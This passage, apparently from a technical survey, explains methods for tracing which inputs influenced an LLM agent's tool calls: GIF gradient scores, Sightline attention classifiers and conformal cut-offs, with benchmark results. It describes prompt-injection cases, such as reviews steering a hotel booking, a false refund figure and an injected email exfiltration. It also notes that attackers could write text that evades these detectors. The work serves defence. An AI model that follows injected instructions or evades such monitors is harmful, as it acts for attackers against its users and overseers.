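| Repeated recommendation | Trusted | Allows | Allows |
| Injected instruction | Untrusted | Stops the agent if the masked run also books the Grand | Blocks the call if the rerun books the Harbour and the judge objects |
| Yes or no | Untrusted | Allows | Allows |

In the yes-or-no case, the masked run produces a summary and no booking, so MELON flags nothing. AttriGuard's rewritten reviews still say that the lift works, so the agent still makes the booking and AttriGuard allows it. Both are right to find no injected command, but an application that labelled the booking as trusted because it passed these checks would hide the reviews' influence. The same caution applies to CausalArmor's corrected actions, because the agent can still read the facts in the cleaned text.

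False facts can be as harmful as commands. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran et al., 2026) defines prompt injection as an attempt to influence a decision that the source has no right to make. In one of its 90 cases, an agent has to settle a refund using the shop's order record, which allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the authorised total as $1,074.99. That claim is already a plain third-person statement, so AttriGuard's basic rewriting would hardly change it, and an agent that relied on it in the original run would probably do so again in the rerun. Labelling the refund amount as untrusted would expose the problem even if nobody recognised the claim as an attack.

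The label alone can't show whether the influence was legitimate. Wang and colleagues point out that a company sending a bill may set the amount, while a job applicant may describe their qualifications but may not decide who gets hired. The untrusted text influences the agent's action in both cases. Someone has to state in the tool policy which decisions each source may make.

This matters most when users ask an agent to follow instructions it finds. MELON raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, and all nine involved such a request, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests are real security risks. In their AgentDojo tests, He and colleagues excluded four user tasks and 62 attack cases, either because the user had handed the decision to outside text or because the attack needed no tool call. The to-do list clearly influenced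 the agent's action, so the untrusted label is correct. The user can then approve each item, or endorse the whole list in advance if they trust everyone who can edit it.

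## What can gradients measure about information flow?

Rerunning a model with a whole page removed or changed shows how that edit affects the output. Gradients show how the output would respond to a very slight change in the page, and a single recorded prompt is enough to compute them. Geometric Information Flow (GIF), a method from Štorek and colleagues, uses gradients to estimate how much the model's next token would reveal about a little random noise added to one passage.

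### Information flow in bits

Ordinary labels record only whether information flowed. Quantitative information flow, an older branch of security research, measures how much. The classic measure is mutual information,

I(U; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U),

where H(Y) is the entropy of Y, a measure in bits of how uncertain Y is, and H(Y | U) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows U.

In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider apply this measure to untrusted data. They define contamination as the amount a user learns about untrusted inputs by observing the trusted inputs and outputs. In their example, a program reads one trusted and one untrusted bit, both random, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Anyone who knows the trusted bit and the output can work out the untrusted bit, so the contamination is one bit. The same formula measures leaks of confidential data,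 with "secret" in place of "untrusted" and "public" in place of "trusted".

Mutual information is an average, so it gives weak assurance against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Suppose one program reveals an entire 80-bit key one time in ten and nothing otherwise, while another always reveals 8 bits of the key. Both leak 8 bits on average, but the second always leaves 72 bits to guess. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) makes this objection for attackers who see only one output or a few. Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, describes an alternative theory that measures how easily an attacker could guess the secret. GIF uses mutual information, so the objection applies to it too.

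### From noise to a score

GIF's definition of flow is based on adding a hypothetical random amount to each number in a passage's embeddings. This noise, U, follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance τ, so τ sets the typical size of the changes. Y is the next token the model writes after reading the altered passage. The flow is the mutual information between the noise and that token, I(U; Y). It is zero if the noise leaves the next token's probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the noise affects them more.

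The score measures information about the noise, not about the content of the passage. A score of 16 bits for a page with a passport number on it therefore does not mean that the output reveals 16 bits of the passport number.

An exact calculation would have to average the model's output over every possible change. Štorek and colleagues instead use derivatives at the original prompt, which follow a small change through the model in three stages:

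1. The Jacobian, J, is a table of derivatives. It shows how the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it predicts the next token, responds to a small change in each number of the passage's embeddings.
2. The matrix W converts the hidden state into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary.
3. The softmax Fisher matrix, F, weights changes in the logits by how visibly they alter the next token's probabilities. If p is the list of those probabilities, F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is a table with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

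Together they give

M = JᵀWᵀFWJ,

where ᵀ means swapping a table's rows and columns. For a small change u in the embeddings, ½uᵀMu approximates the KL divergence between the new and the original next-token probabilities, a standard measure of how easy it is to tell two distributions apart. Each eigenvalue λ of M gives the strength of this effect in one direction of change.

Štorek and colleagues then replace the model with a simpler channel that has the same M but outputs a list of noisy numbers instead of a token. The information that passes through this channel has an exact formula, which they call the capacity:

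capacity = ½ log det(I + τM) = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ).

Here det is the determinant and I is the identity matrix. GIF measures flow by the capacity, which is in bits when the logarithm is base 2.

### One bit from one number

If M has a single eigenvalue of 3 and τ is 1, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit.

To see where the 3 could come from, suppose a single number represents the whole review page, and the model gives the hotel names "Harbour" and "Grand" a probability of p = ½ each. Suppose also that raising the number by one raises Grand's logit by 3.46 relative to Harbour's. With only two possible tokens, M is p(1 − p) times the square of this slope, which is ¼ × 3.46² ≈ 3.

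Calculated numerically, the actual flow in this example is about 0.53 bits, so the capacity is almost twice as large. The gap can be much wider. If the slope were 40, M would be 400 and the capacity 4.3 bits, even though a choice between two hotels can carry at most one bit.

Similarly, one token from a real vocabulary of 200,000 tokens can carry at most log₂(200,000), or about 17.6 bits. The hiring example's scores of 82 bits for the hidden instruction and 27 bits for the employer's criteria both exceed this limit, so they must be either totals over several tokens or loose upper bounds.

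Totals can also count the same information twice. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that reveals the last bit of an untrusted number on its first run and the last two bits on its second. Adding the two runs' scores gives three bits, but the user learns only two. The hiring scores are therefore more useful for comparing passages than as amounts of information.

### What the proof covers

Štorek and colleagues prove that GIF is locally sound, meaning that

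I(U; Y) ≤ capacity + o(τ),

where o(τ) is an error that becomes negligible relative to τ as τ shrinks towards zero. The proof makes three moves:

- The exact flow compares the next-token probabilities after each change with their average over all changes, which is too hard to compute. The proof compares them with the original probabilities instead, which can only increase the result.
- For small changes, M determines this comparison. On average it equals τ/2 times the trace of M (the sum of its eigenvalues), plus an error that shrinks faster than τ. The bell curve allows large changes too, but they become so rare as τ shrinks that they do not affect the limit.
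- The proof replaces the trace term with the capacity, which is never larger. The difference shrinks in proportion to τ², so the o(τ) term absorbs it.

The proof checker Lean 4 has verified all of these steps, which assume that the hidden state changes almost linearly near the original embeddings. Lean does not check whether a particular model meets this assumption, whether the software computes the score correctly or whether the inputs are labelled correctly. Xu and colleagues later derived one of their computer-checked results from GIF's Lean theorem.

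The theorem also does not state how small τ has to be. In the earlier example where the logit for "book" is 20u, take u = 1 and τ = 1. The capacity is less than a millionth of a bit, because the signal vanishes when the model is confident. But the noise makes u negative about 16% of the time, which reverses the decision, so the actual flow is about 0.57 bits.

Attackers write words rather than adding small amounts of noise to embeddings. Changing "the lift works" to "the lift is broken" may move the embeddings much further than the theorem covers, and replacing the whole review moves them further still.

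Each score also holds the rest of the prompt fixed, including the agent's own earlier text. If that text includes a plan the agent copied from a review, the plan can hide the review's influence on a later call, as it can in deletion tests. An application would then have to trace the influence from the call to the plan and from the plan to the review.

### A cheaper estimate

Calculating M exactly takes one backward pass, the computation that produces derivatives, for each number in the hidden state. That is 2,880 passes for GPT OSS 120B and 5,376 for Gemma 4 31B, two of the models in the experiments. Štorek and colleagues instead estimate only the trace of M, which they call the influence. The capacity is at most half the trace times τ, and the two are close when τ is small. With an eigenvalue of 3, this upper bound is 2.2 bits at τ = 1, compared with a capacity of 1 bit, but at τ = 0.01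 they differ by only 1.5%.

To estimate the trace, the software draws a random list of numbers z and computes zᵀMz, which equals the trace on average. It never has to build M. Each draw takes one derivative calculation in the direction of z, some arithmetic on the logits and one backward pass. An existing algorithm, Hutch++, needs relatively few of these products. If their number ℓ satisfies

ℓ ≥ 2 + 4 / (ε√δ),

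the estimate is within a fraction ε of the true trace with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Dividing the estimate by 1 − ε then gives a safe upper limit with the same probability, apart from the o(τ) error. Lean checks this last step but takes the guarantee for Hutch++ as given.

By this formula, getting within 50% of the trace with 95% probability takes 38 products, and getting within 10% takes 181. The 5% chance of failure applies to each passage separately. In an application that scored 1,000 tokens, up to 50 estimates would fall outside the stated range on average.

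Štorek and colleagues compared estimated and exact scores for 150 tokens from AgentDojo tool calls, using the small model Qwen 3 0.6B. Even at the setting that used the least compute, the estimate ranked the input tokens almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.957. The scores themselves were less accurate, with a relative error of 63% at that setting and 36% at the one that used the most compute. The estimate is therefore good at finding the most influential text, but it doesn't accurately measure influence in bits.

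Even when the trace is exact, it can rank passages differently from the capacity. A passage with one eigenvalue of 15 has a larger trace than a passage with three eigenvalues of 3 (15 against 9), but at τ = 1 it has a smaller capacity (2 bits against 3).

### Finding the text behind a violation

The main experiments used agents built on six open models: Qwen 3 (8B, 14B and 32B), GPT OSS (20B and 120B) and Gemma 4 (31B). The AgentDojo and MSB benchmarks test prompt injection. MSB focuses on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to software. AgentDAM tests whether an agent reveals private data while using GitLab, Reddit and shopping sites.

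These benchmarks record whether an agent broke the rules, but not which inputs influenced each action, so Štorek and colleagues used an indirect test. For each action, such as a tool call, they ranked the earlier tokens by score and calculated what share of the top k came from injected or private text. A run's score was its highest share for any action. They then measured how often a run with a violation scored higher than a run without one (the AUROC, for which 50% is chance).

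The table gives averages over the six models. The first number in each cell uses the top 5 tokens and the second the top 50.

| Benchmark | GIF | Simple gradient | RTBAS attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 75%, 91% | 73%, 90% | 56%, 84% |
| MSB | 84%, 92% | 84%, 92% | 53%, 76% |
| AgentDAM | 64%, 75% | 61%, 74% | 54%, 57% |

The simple gradient measures only the effect on the logit of the token that the model wrote, whereas GIF accounts for the probabilities of all possible tokens. GIF's lead over the simple gradient is at most three percentage points, so the Fisher matrix, which the proof depends on, contributed little to the accuracy. The RTBAS column shows results for the experimenters' own version of the RTBAS attention method. That version did much worse than GIF on average but better with Gemma on AgentDojo, where it scored 94% against GIF's 80% for the top 50 tokens.

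The experimenters also asked GPT-5.5 to pick out the influential tokens in a sample of runs. GIF did better, with an average AUROC of 87% compared with GPT-5.5's 78%, and cost about a ninth as much.

The project page, *Information Flow Control* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), reports near-perfect recall for GIF even without a judge. Recall is the share of violations that a method catches, and it depends on a cut-off. AUROC covers every cut-off, so a high value does not establish that any particular cut-off would work well. The test also relied on benchmark annotations showing which tokens were malicious or private. A deployed system might know that a web page is untrusted, but not which sentence on it is an attack.

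The scores can add information to a benchmark's verdict. In one AgentDojo run, an injected instruction told the agent to send the text of someone's email to an outside address. The agent wrote to that address but sent details of a calendar event instead, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the information in the recipient's address to the injected text. This is the useful result for integrity, because the attacker had chosen where the message went.

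### Adding a judge

In a second experiment, a language model acted as a judge and made the final decision to allow or deny each action. GIF selected the one, two or three passages that most influenced the action, and the judge received them with a little surrounding text, the user's task and the proposed action. For comparison, the same judge read the entire run.

Štorek and colleagues scored the judges on F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct), and F2, which gives more weight to recall. Across all models and measures, judges given the selected passages scored 0.97 to 1.22 times as high as judges given the full record. The smallest judge, Qwen 3 8B, gained most, and its F1 rose by 9–12%. On MSB, its F2 came within about one percentage point of GPT-5.5's.

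| Benchmarks | Judge's token use with one passage, relative to the full run |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo and MSB | 27–37% |
| AgentDAM | 76–81% |

The saving on AgentDAM was smaller because its agent does not keep a long conversation history, so there is less irrelevant text to remove. These figures cover the tokens the judge reads and writes, but not the computation of the gradients.

In the paper, Qwen 3 8B with three selected passages matched GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo and MSB at less than 1/81 of the cost. Selecting passages reduced token use by a factor of 3.7 at most, so most of this saving came from using a much cheaper judge.

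Štorek and colleagues also used a small stand-in model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to compute the scores for AgentDojo runs by Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 120B. F1 changed by no more than 0.7 percentage points, even though GPT OSS 120B is 200 times larger than the stand-in and from a different family. They suggest that GIF might therefore work for agents built on closed models.

The soundness proof limits the flow only through the model whose derivatives the software computed, so scores from Qwen 3 0.6B prove nothing about the flow through GPT OSS 120B. They are, however, evidence that both models tend to respond to the same parts of a prompt. All the agents in these experiments used open models, so the experiments did not test the suggestion about closed ones.

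### Turning bits into a label

Labelling an output requires a yes-or-no decision about each input, so a score in bits needs a cut-off. In the hiring example, a cut-off of 10 bits would count all three parts of the prompt as influences, a cut-off of 20 would exclude the neutral text, which scored 16, and a cut-off of 50 would leave only the hidden instruction. The scores also depend on τ, which the designer chooses. For the same model and prompt, an eigenvalue of 3 gives one bit at τ = 1 and two bits at τ = 5.

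Ranking the inputs avoids the choice of units, but an application must still decide which labels to keep. If it kept the labels of the top three passages, it would sometimes keep labels it did not need, because three passages would rank highest even if the model ignored all the untrusted text. It would also drop the label of a fourth passage that mattered.

Xu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a cut-off at which GIF would miss about 1% of the inputs that reached the output. With this setting, GIF removed only 0.6% to 12.1% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model and the version of the score. With a cut-off chosen for overall accuracy, the better version of GIF scored 60–68 out of 100, compared with about 47 for a rule that reports every input as an influence. Xu and colleagues used their own implementation and judged it by reach, whereas GIF measures sensitivity to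 small changes. But an application that passes on labels needs something close to reach, so the result is a serious problem for using GIF alone.

The amount of influence is also a poor guide to its importance. One bit is enough to choose between the Harbour and the Grand, while a harmless summary of the reviews might carry many bits. Designers would therefore need to set different cut-offs for different parts of an action, such as a lower one for a payment's recipient than for the wording of its description.

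A judge can take such differences into account, but its permission doesn't justify a trusted label, and neither does a pass from MELON or AttriGuard. The application has to record the influence separately. Otherwise, a later tool call could use an approved booking as if only trusted sources had influenced it.

A score of zero also needs care, because it does not rule out influence. In one AgentDAM run, an agent turned private notes into a public Reddit comment that mentioned a neighbour's name but not the home address. GIF gave the address a score of zero, while an attention measure gave it 9%. Štorek and colleagues treat the zero as a certificate that no information flowed, but it shows only that tiny changes to the address would not have affected the comment. A different address might still have led the agent to write something else.

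## Can attention show which inputs were used, with a known error rate?

When a model is confident, GIF can give a score near zero to an input that decided the output. Xu and colleagues built Sightline, which measures attention instead, because a confident output does not shrink the attention weights. Sightline runs an open model once over a recorded prompt and output and measures the attention from the output to each input. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, then decides which inputs were used. An input counts as used if its content appears in the output in some form or determined a decision. Developers choose what share of used inputs Sightline may miss on average, for example 1%.

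Researchers disagree about whether attention explains a model's behaviour. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation and that their tests had not shown attention to be useless. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the question as still contested and notes that the early studies mostly tested models that classify text rather than write it. Sightline's theory avoids much of this dispute because it concerns whether information could have travelled from an input to the output, not how important the input was.

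### The only route between tokens

A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates all the lists. Attention is the only operation that moves information from one token's list to another's, so if the review page affected the word "Harbour" in the booking, the effect passed through attention in at least one layer.

Xu and colleagues turn this into a bound, starting with a single attention head. The head compares a query from the later token t with a key from each earlier token s. The better they match, the larger the weight a that s receives. The head then adds up the tokens' values, multiplied by their weights, and passes on the result. If the list h for token s changes slightly, the head's output o at token t changes at the rate

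∂oₜ/∂hₛ = aₜₛ · W_O [ W_V + (vₛ − ōₜ) qₜᵀ W_K / √d ],

where q is the query, v the value, ō the weighted average of all the values, d the length of the query, and W_O, W_V and W_K are tables of learned numbers. The first term in the brackets is the change in the value that the head passes on. The second is the change in the key, which alters how much attention s receives. The weight a multiplies both, so a head that gives a token no attention cannot pass on a small change in it.

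The full bound covers every route from the input to the output through the layers, including routes through other tokens, and scales the effect by the attention weight at each step. If no route exists, small changes to the input have no effect on the output. Lean has checked this result and the paper's twelve other results.

In practice, this theorem alone rules out hardly any inputs as influences, because the usual formula for attention gives every earlier token a weight above zero, except in layers that attend only to a recent window of text. Like GIF's theorem, this theorem covers only small changes. A designer can use it to decide where to look for evidence, but not to decide how much attention is too little to matter.

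The theorem also does not fully cover hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers. A state-space layer keeps a running summary of the text so far. A token can make the layer discard part of that summary, and so affect the output even if no later token attends to it.

### Heavy attention to unused text

According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token of a prompt frequently gets the largest weight in 98% of the attention heads in LLaMA and other widely used models, even when it is only a marker for the start of the text. Tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever their content are called attention sinks. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many sinks have little effect because a token's contribution to a head's output depends on both its weight and the size of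 its value, and sinks often have small values.

Attention heads can also cancel each other out. Suppose head A gives 60% of its attention to the breakfast reviews and 40% to the travel page. Head C attends only to the reviews, and it subtracts 0.6 times what head A would output if it also attended only to the reviews. The reviews then contribute 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the travel page contributes 0.4. Both heads attend more to the reviews than to the travel page, but only the travel page affects the output.

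Xu and colleagues use an example like this to prove that if more attention can only raise an input's score, some unused inputs will always rank above used ones. A classifier must therefore be able to count attention from some heads as evidence against use. When they prevented this, the share of cases in which a used input outranked an unused one (the AUROC) fell from 96.5% to about 92% on their development data.

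### Almost no attention to text that matters

The user wants the Harbour booked unless a guest says the lift is broken. An attention head might attend strongly to complaints about the lift and otherwise attend to an attention sink. If the reviews mention only breakfast, the head hardly attends to them, but it would attend strongly to a single complaint about the lift, and that would stop the booking.

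A version with numbers has the same form as the earlier example of a confident decision. Let u be 1 if the reviews contain a complaint and −1 if they do not, and let the head's matching score be 20u for the reviews and 0 for the sink. The reviews' share of attention is then

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−20u)).

This is about two parts in a billion with no complaint. A complaint raises it to almost 1 and changes the output. Xu and colleagues compare this to an implicit flow through a branch that a program did not take.

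The data contained no such extreme case. Each of the 11,746 used inputs received a weight of 1% or more from at least 11 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads, and the median used input received that much from over 1,000. But this is only weak reassurance about the lift, because the labels record visible use. If a missing complaint shaped the decision, a labeller would probably mark the reviews as unused.

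### From attention weights to a decision

For each input, Sightline takes three measurements from every head:

- the average attention that the output pays to the input
- the highest attention at any point in the output, which can reveal that a single word came from the input
- the input's share of the attention paid to the prompt, leaving out the first token

It uses the logarithms of these numbers, so that the difference between 0.01% and 0.1% counts as much as the difference between 1% and 10%. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 3 × 36 × 32 = 3,456 numbers per input.

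A logistic regression combines them into one score,

z = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + b,

where each φ is a measurement rescaled to a common range, each w is a weight learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. In one example, a prompt contained a query that decided a short answer and a delimiter that the model attended to but did not use. The query scored +5.7 and the delimiter −6.7.

When Xu and colleagues averaged the attention heads in each layer instead of keeping them separate, accuracy fell by 6.6 to 13.7 points. Weighting attention by the size of the values, which should help with attention sinks, made no improvement on Qwen3-8B.

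The measurements cover only direct attention from the output to the input. On Qwen3-8B, this direct route accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of deleting an input, and adding routes through one other token did not improve accuracy. The models ran with reasoning switched off, so these figures don't cover agents that write a plan first. For such agents, an application would also have to trace the plan's sources, as with GIF.

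### Setting the miss rate

Sightline sets its cut-off using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to turn any score into a decision with a known average error rate.

Suppose a developer accepts a miss rate α of 10% and has labelled model calls from n = 19 software projects. The developer picks one used input at random from each project and sorts their scores from lowest to highest:

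−1.8, −0.6, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, …

The cut-off is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Here k = 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the cut-off is −0.6. In a new project, the tool drops the review page's label from the output if the page scores −1.4 and keeps it if the page scores 0.1.

If a new project resembles the others, the score of a used input from it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The tool misses the input only if its score ranks first or second, so the probability of a miss is at most 2/20, or 10%.

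This argument doesn't depend on how the tool computes its scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, though the results are then useless. With random scores, the tool would drop the labels of about 10% of the used inputs and about 10% of the unused inputs. A good score has the same miss rate but drops the labels of far more unused inputs.

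The developer takes only one input per project because calls in the same project often share a prompt template and fail together. Treating them as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The tool can drop labels at a low miss rate only if there are many projects. At α = 1%, k is zero with fewer than 99 projects, so the tool drops no labels. With 1,000 projects, k is 10.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how the error rate varies with a single calibration set. By that formula, the cut-off from 19 projects has a 42% chance of missing more than 10% of used inputs and an 8% chance of missing more than 20%. With 1,000 projects and a target of 1%, the actual rate has a 46% chance of exceeding 1%, but only about a 7% chance of exceeding 1.5%. A developer who wants to be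 at least 90% confident that the rate is no higher than 1% can use the 6th-lowest score as the cut-off instead of the 10th.

Averaging over inputs can also hide a high error rate for some groups of inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method that is always right for a group making up 90% of the population and always wrong for the other 10%, so its average is still the promised 90%. Similarly, an estimator could miss about 1% of used inputs overall but a much larger share of those behind yes-or-no decisions. Developers can calibrate such groups separately if they can identify them in advance and have enough examples of each.

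The known error rate assumes that new calls resemble the calibration calls. An attacker can break that assumption by writing text designed to get a low score.

### Tests on unseen programs

Xu and colleagues trained Sightline on model calls from one collection of open-source Python projects and tested it on another. The second collection had 2,842 places where a program calls a model, drawn from 2,103 repository families (a repository together with its copies). This collection contained 4,918 inputs for each of four small open models: Qwen3-8B, Granite 4.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. The first three are transformers, and Nemotron is a hybrid with only four attention layers.

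For every input, three language models from different companies (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1) read the prompt, the input and the output, and each decided whether the output reflected the input. They then saw one another's answers and reasons for up to three rounds, and the majority's answer became the reference label. Their agreement before discussion was 0.76 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a sample of 200 inputs that two of the paper's authors also labelled, agreement among all five was 0.74.

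If the labellers marked about 13% of inputs as unused, a kappa of 0.76 means any two of them disagreed on roughly 5% of inputs before discussion. The 1% miss rate is therefore measured against labels that are uncertain by more than 1%.

The comparison covered seven other methods: leave-one-out removal, ContextCite, replacement with an alternative text, GIF, the RTBAS screener, and two attention methods, AttnTrace and AT2. AttnTrace averages an input's highest attention scores over random parts of the context, and AT2 learns a weight for each attention head by predicting the effects of removing inputs.

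The accuracy column below shows Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for used and unused inputs. Keeping every label scores about 47. The last column shows the share of unnecessary labels each method removed when calibrated to a 1% miss rate on half of the new repositories and tested on the other half. Ranges cover the four models.

| Method | Accuracy (Macro-F1) | Unnecessary labels removed |
|---|---|---|
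| Sightline | 81.1–86.7 | 43.9–65.6% |
| Replacement | 78.7–80.5 | 15.0–22.2% |
| ContextCite | 76.6–79.1 | 14.6–18.8% |
| Leave-one-out | 75.2–78.8 | 13.2–18.9% |
| RTBAS screener | 72.9–74.1 | 14.7–29.4% |
| AT2 | 71.3–75.9 | 1.1–37.7% |
| AttnTrace | 65.2–70.3 | 21.8–26.8% |
| GIF, summed over 32 tokens | 59.6–67.8 | 0.6–12.1% |

Sightline had the highest accuracy on all four models, though its lead over replacement and ContextCite on Nemotron could be due to chance. Its lead was much larger in the last column, where it removed 1.6 to 2.6 times as many unnecessary labels as the best alternative on each model. With the stricter cut-off that gives 90% confidence in the miss rate, it removed 33.7–58.0% of them.

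Part of Sightline's advantage could come from training on the same kind of labels that the test used. To check this, Xu and colleagues gave every other method a classifier trained on those labels, along with basic facts such as output length. All seven still scored at least 3.2 points lower than Sightline.

They also ran a test that needed no labellers. They placed unique names, words, numbers or web addresses in prompts and kept the 476 cases in which the model copied one into its output. Sightline detected all 476, while the RTBAS screener found 42–77% of them, depending on the model. Exact copying is the easiest kind of use to recognise, so this result doesn't show how well Sightline detects subtler influences.

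Štorek and colleagues found the opposite order for GIF and RTBAS in their own tests. They measured how well each method ranked the tokens behind a security violation, whereas Xu and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no decision about every input to an ordinary program. Each team also reimplemented the other's method and found that its own came first. Nobody has published an independent comparison.

When Xu and colleagues calibrated Sightline on the older collection of projects, it still removed 43.8–60.1% of unnecessary labels from the new one and missed about 1% of used inputs. That calibration used only 152 to 155 repository families, so k was 1 and the cut-off was the lowest score in the sample. A developer who calibrated once with a sample of this size would have about a one-in-five chance of a miss rate above 1%. The reported results are averages over 500 samples, so they don't have this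 uncertainty.

### Confident outputs and repeated text

Gradient methods do badly in this comparison largely because they shrink as the model becomes more confident. If p is the probability of the token that the model wrote, Xu and colleagues prove that

size of the gradient of log p ≤ √2 · (1 − p) · ‖J‖,

where ‖J‖ measures how strongly the logits respond to the input. At p = 0.999, the gradient can be at most 0.14% of ‖J‖. A similar bound applies to GIF's influence score. In the earlier example where the logit for "book" is 20u, GIF's influence score is only 8.2 × 10⁻⁷. The model computes its attention weights before it converts logits into probabilities, so they have no factor of 1 − p.

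Calibrating the cut-off to miss only 1% of used inputs makes the problem worse, because the cut-off then has to be below the scores of about 99% of them. If more than 1% score near zero because the model was confident, the cut-off will be near zero too. The method can then remove only the labels of inputs with even lower scores, which is why GIF removed so few labels.

Deleting an input avoids this problem if the deletion changes the decision, but it fails when another copy of the text remains. To measure this failure, the experimenters added two more copies of an input and an unrelated distractor to each prompt, and kept the cases where the output still used the input. They checked how often each method scored the original above the distractor. A second test looked at the 20% of outputs in which the model was most confident. Both columns show AUROC, where 50% is chance.

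| Method | Two extra copies | Most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 99.0–100.0% | 90.9–96.0% |
| Replacement | 88.3–91.8% | 87.3–90.1% |
| ContextCite | 64.9–90.4% | 89.4–90.2% |
| Leave-one-out | 54.0–68.8% | 84.2–88.9% |
| RTBAS screener | 84.2–98.7% | 82.8–88.5% |
| AT2 | 88.2–99.6% | 87.9–89.4% |
| AttnTrace | 70.6–95.9% | 78.6–86.3% |
| GIF, summed over 32 tokens | 62.6–73.7% | 62.5–75.3% |

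Leave-one-out scored 92.9–96.6% before the experimenters added the copies, so two copies were enough to bring it close to chance on some models. This is the same situation as the two review pages that both tell the assistant to book the Grand. However, the copies in the experiment were harmless text, and nobody had written them to lower their own attention scores.

Confident outputs are also the hardest for Sightline. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-8B, the researchers calibrated the methods to miss 5% of used inputs overall. Among the most confident fifth of outputs, Sightline missed 10.1%, leave-one-out 18.5% and GIF 27.4%. When the researchers calibrated each fifth separately to a target of 1%, Sightline missed less than 1% in every fifth and still removed 42.5–61.0% of unnecessary labels.

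An input can influence the output even if replacing it with one particular text changes nothing. For 84 used inputs with very confident outputs, the usual replacement text left the output the same, but a different text changed it. Sightline identified 79.8% of these inputs as used, ContextCite 61.9% and leave-one-out 46.4%. Attention can therefore reveal some influences that a tester would miss by trying only the usual replacement.

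### How few labels there are to remove

Only 12–14% of the inputs in these programs did not reach the output, because the model ignored them, lacked the context to use them or refused the request. Even a perfect estimator could therefore remove only about 13 unnecessary labels per 100 inputs. At the 1% setting, Sightline would remove six to nine of these, along with roughly one label that the output needed. This suggests that about one in ten of the labels it removes would be a mistake, but the estimate is rough because the 1% is an average over places in the code rather than over inputs.

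The share of unused inputs may be lower still in some programs. Of the 8,119 inputs in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, only 7% had no visible effect on the output. In a program with so few unused inputs, conservative propagation is already close to correct at the model call, so a developer would gain little by risking the loss of a needed label.

The exact percentages also depend on input values made up by a language model, because Xu and colleagues could not record what real users typed into these programs. The model read the code and proposed a value for each input. Three authors judged 95 of 100 such values plausible. When other models proposed new values for a sample, 96–98% of the inputs kept the same label.

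### Closed models and cost

For a closed model, Sightline can give the recorded prompt and output to an open model and measure that model's attention. To test this, Xu and colleagues treated each of their four models as closed in turn and used the other three to analyse its outputs. Compared with using the model's own attention, accuracy changed by −4.2 to +3.2 points, with an average change of −0.4. With Qwen3-8B as the stand-in, accuracy was 14.3 to 15.5 points higher than with a simple search for text that the input and output share.

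This is encouraging, but all four models are small and open. A large closed model may use an input in ways that an 8-billion-parameter model would not detect. Many closed models also hide some or all of their reasoning, so the stand-in would not have access to a hidden plan that connected the input to the output. The experiment measured accuracy, not the miss rate, and calibrating on the stand-in's own outputs does not guarantee a miss rate for another model's outputs.

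Sightline took a median of 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call on one GPU. The RTBAS screener and the methods based on removal or replacement took 1.5 to 2.8 times as long, and GIF took 7 to 14 times as long. If the application runs the model itself, it can record the attention while the model writes, which added about 2% to Qwen3-8B's generation time. Each of the three labellers took about 13 seconds and cost four cents per input. An agent's history may be much longer than the prompts in this test, and the time for a separate run would grow with it.

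### Removing labels from an agent's tool calls

In the last experiment, Xu and colleagues recorded a Qwen3-8B agent under attack on the AgentDojo benchmark and analysed 120 of its turns, which contained 517 pairs of an input and a tool call. They set the miss rate at 5% instead of 1% and calibrated on other runs from the same benchmark.

Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of used inputs. AttnTrace removed 38.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the other six methods each removed at most 15.7%. The experimenters then applied a policy that blocks any call with side effects if it carries an untrusted label. The agent was carrying out an attack in 34 calls, and the labels Sightline kept were enough to block all 34.

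There were no failures in 34 cases, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8% (at 95% confidence). Also, the calibration runs contained the same kinds of attack as the test, and the attackers had not tried to evade Sightline.

The benefit to users is harder to judge, because the experiment counted labels rather than completed tasks. A tool call stays blocked as long as it carries even one untrusted label, so removing half of the unnecessary labels may unblock far fewer than half of the harmless calls. For example, if the assistant has read three irrelevant review pages and Sightline removes the labels from only two of them, the user still has to confirm the booking.

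Sightline also changes only the labels on existing calls, not the calls themselves. If a review page contained an instruction to book the Grand and Sightline wrongly rules out that page as an influence, the application makes that booking.

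## How well do language models judge which inputs mattered?

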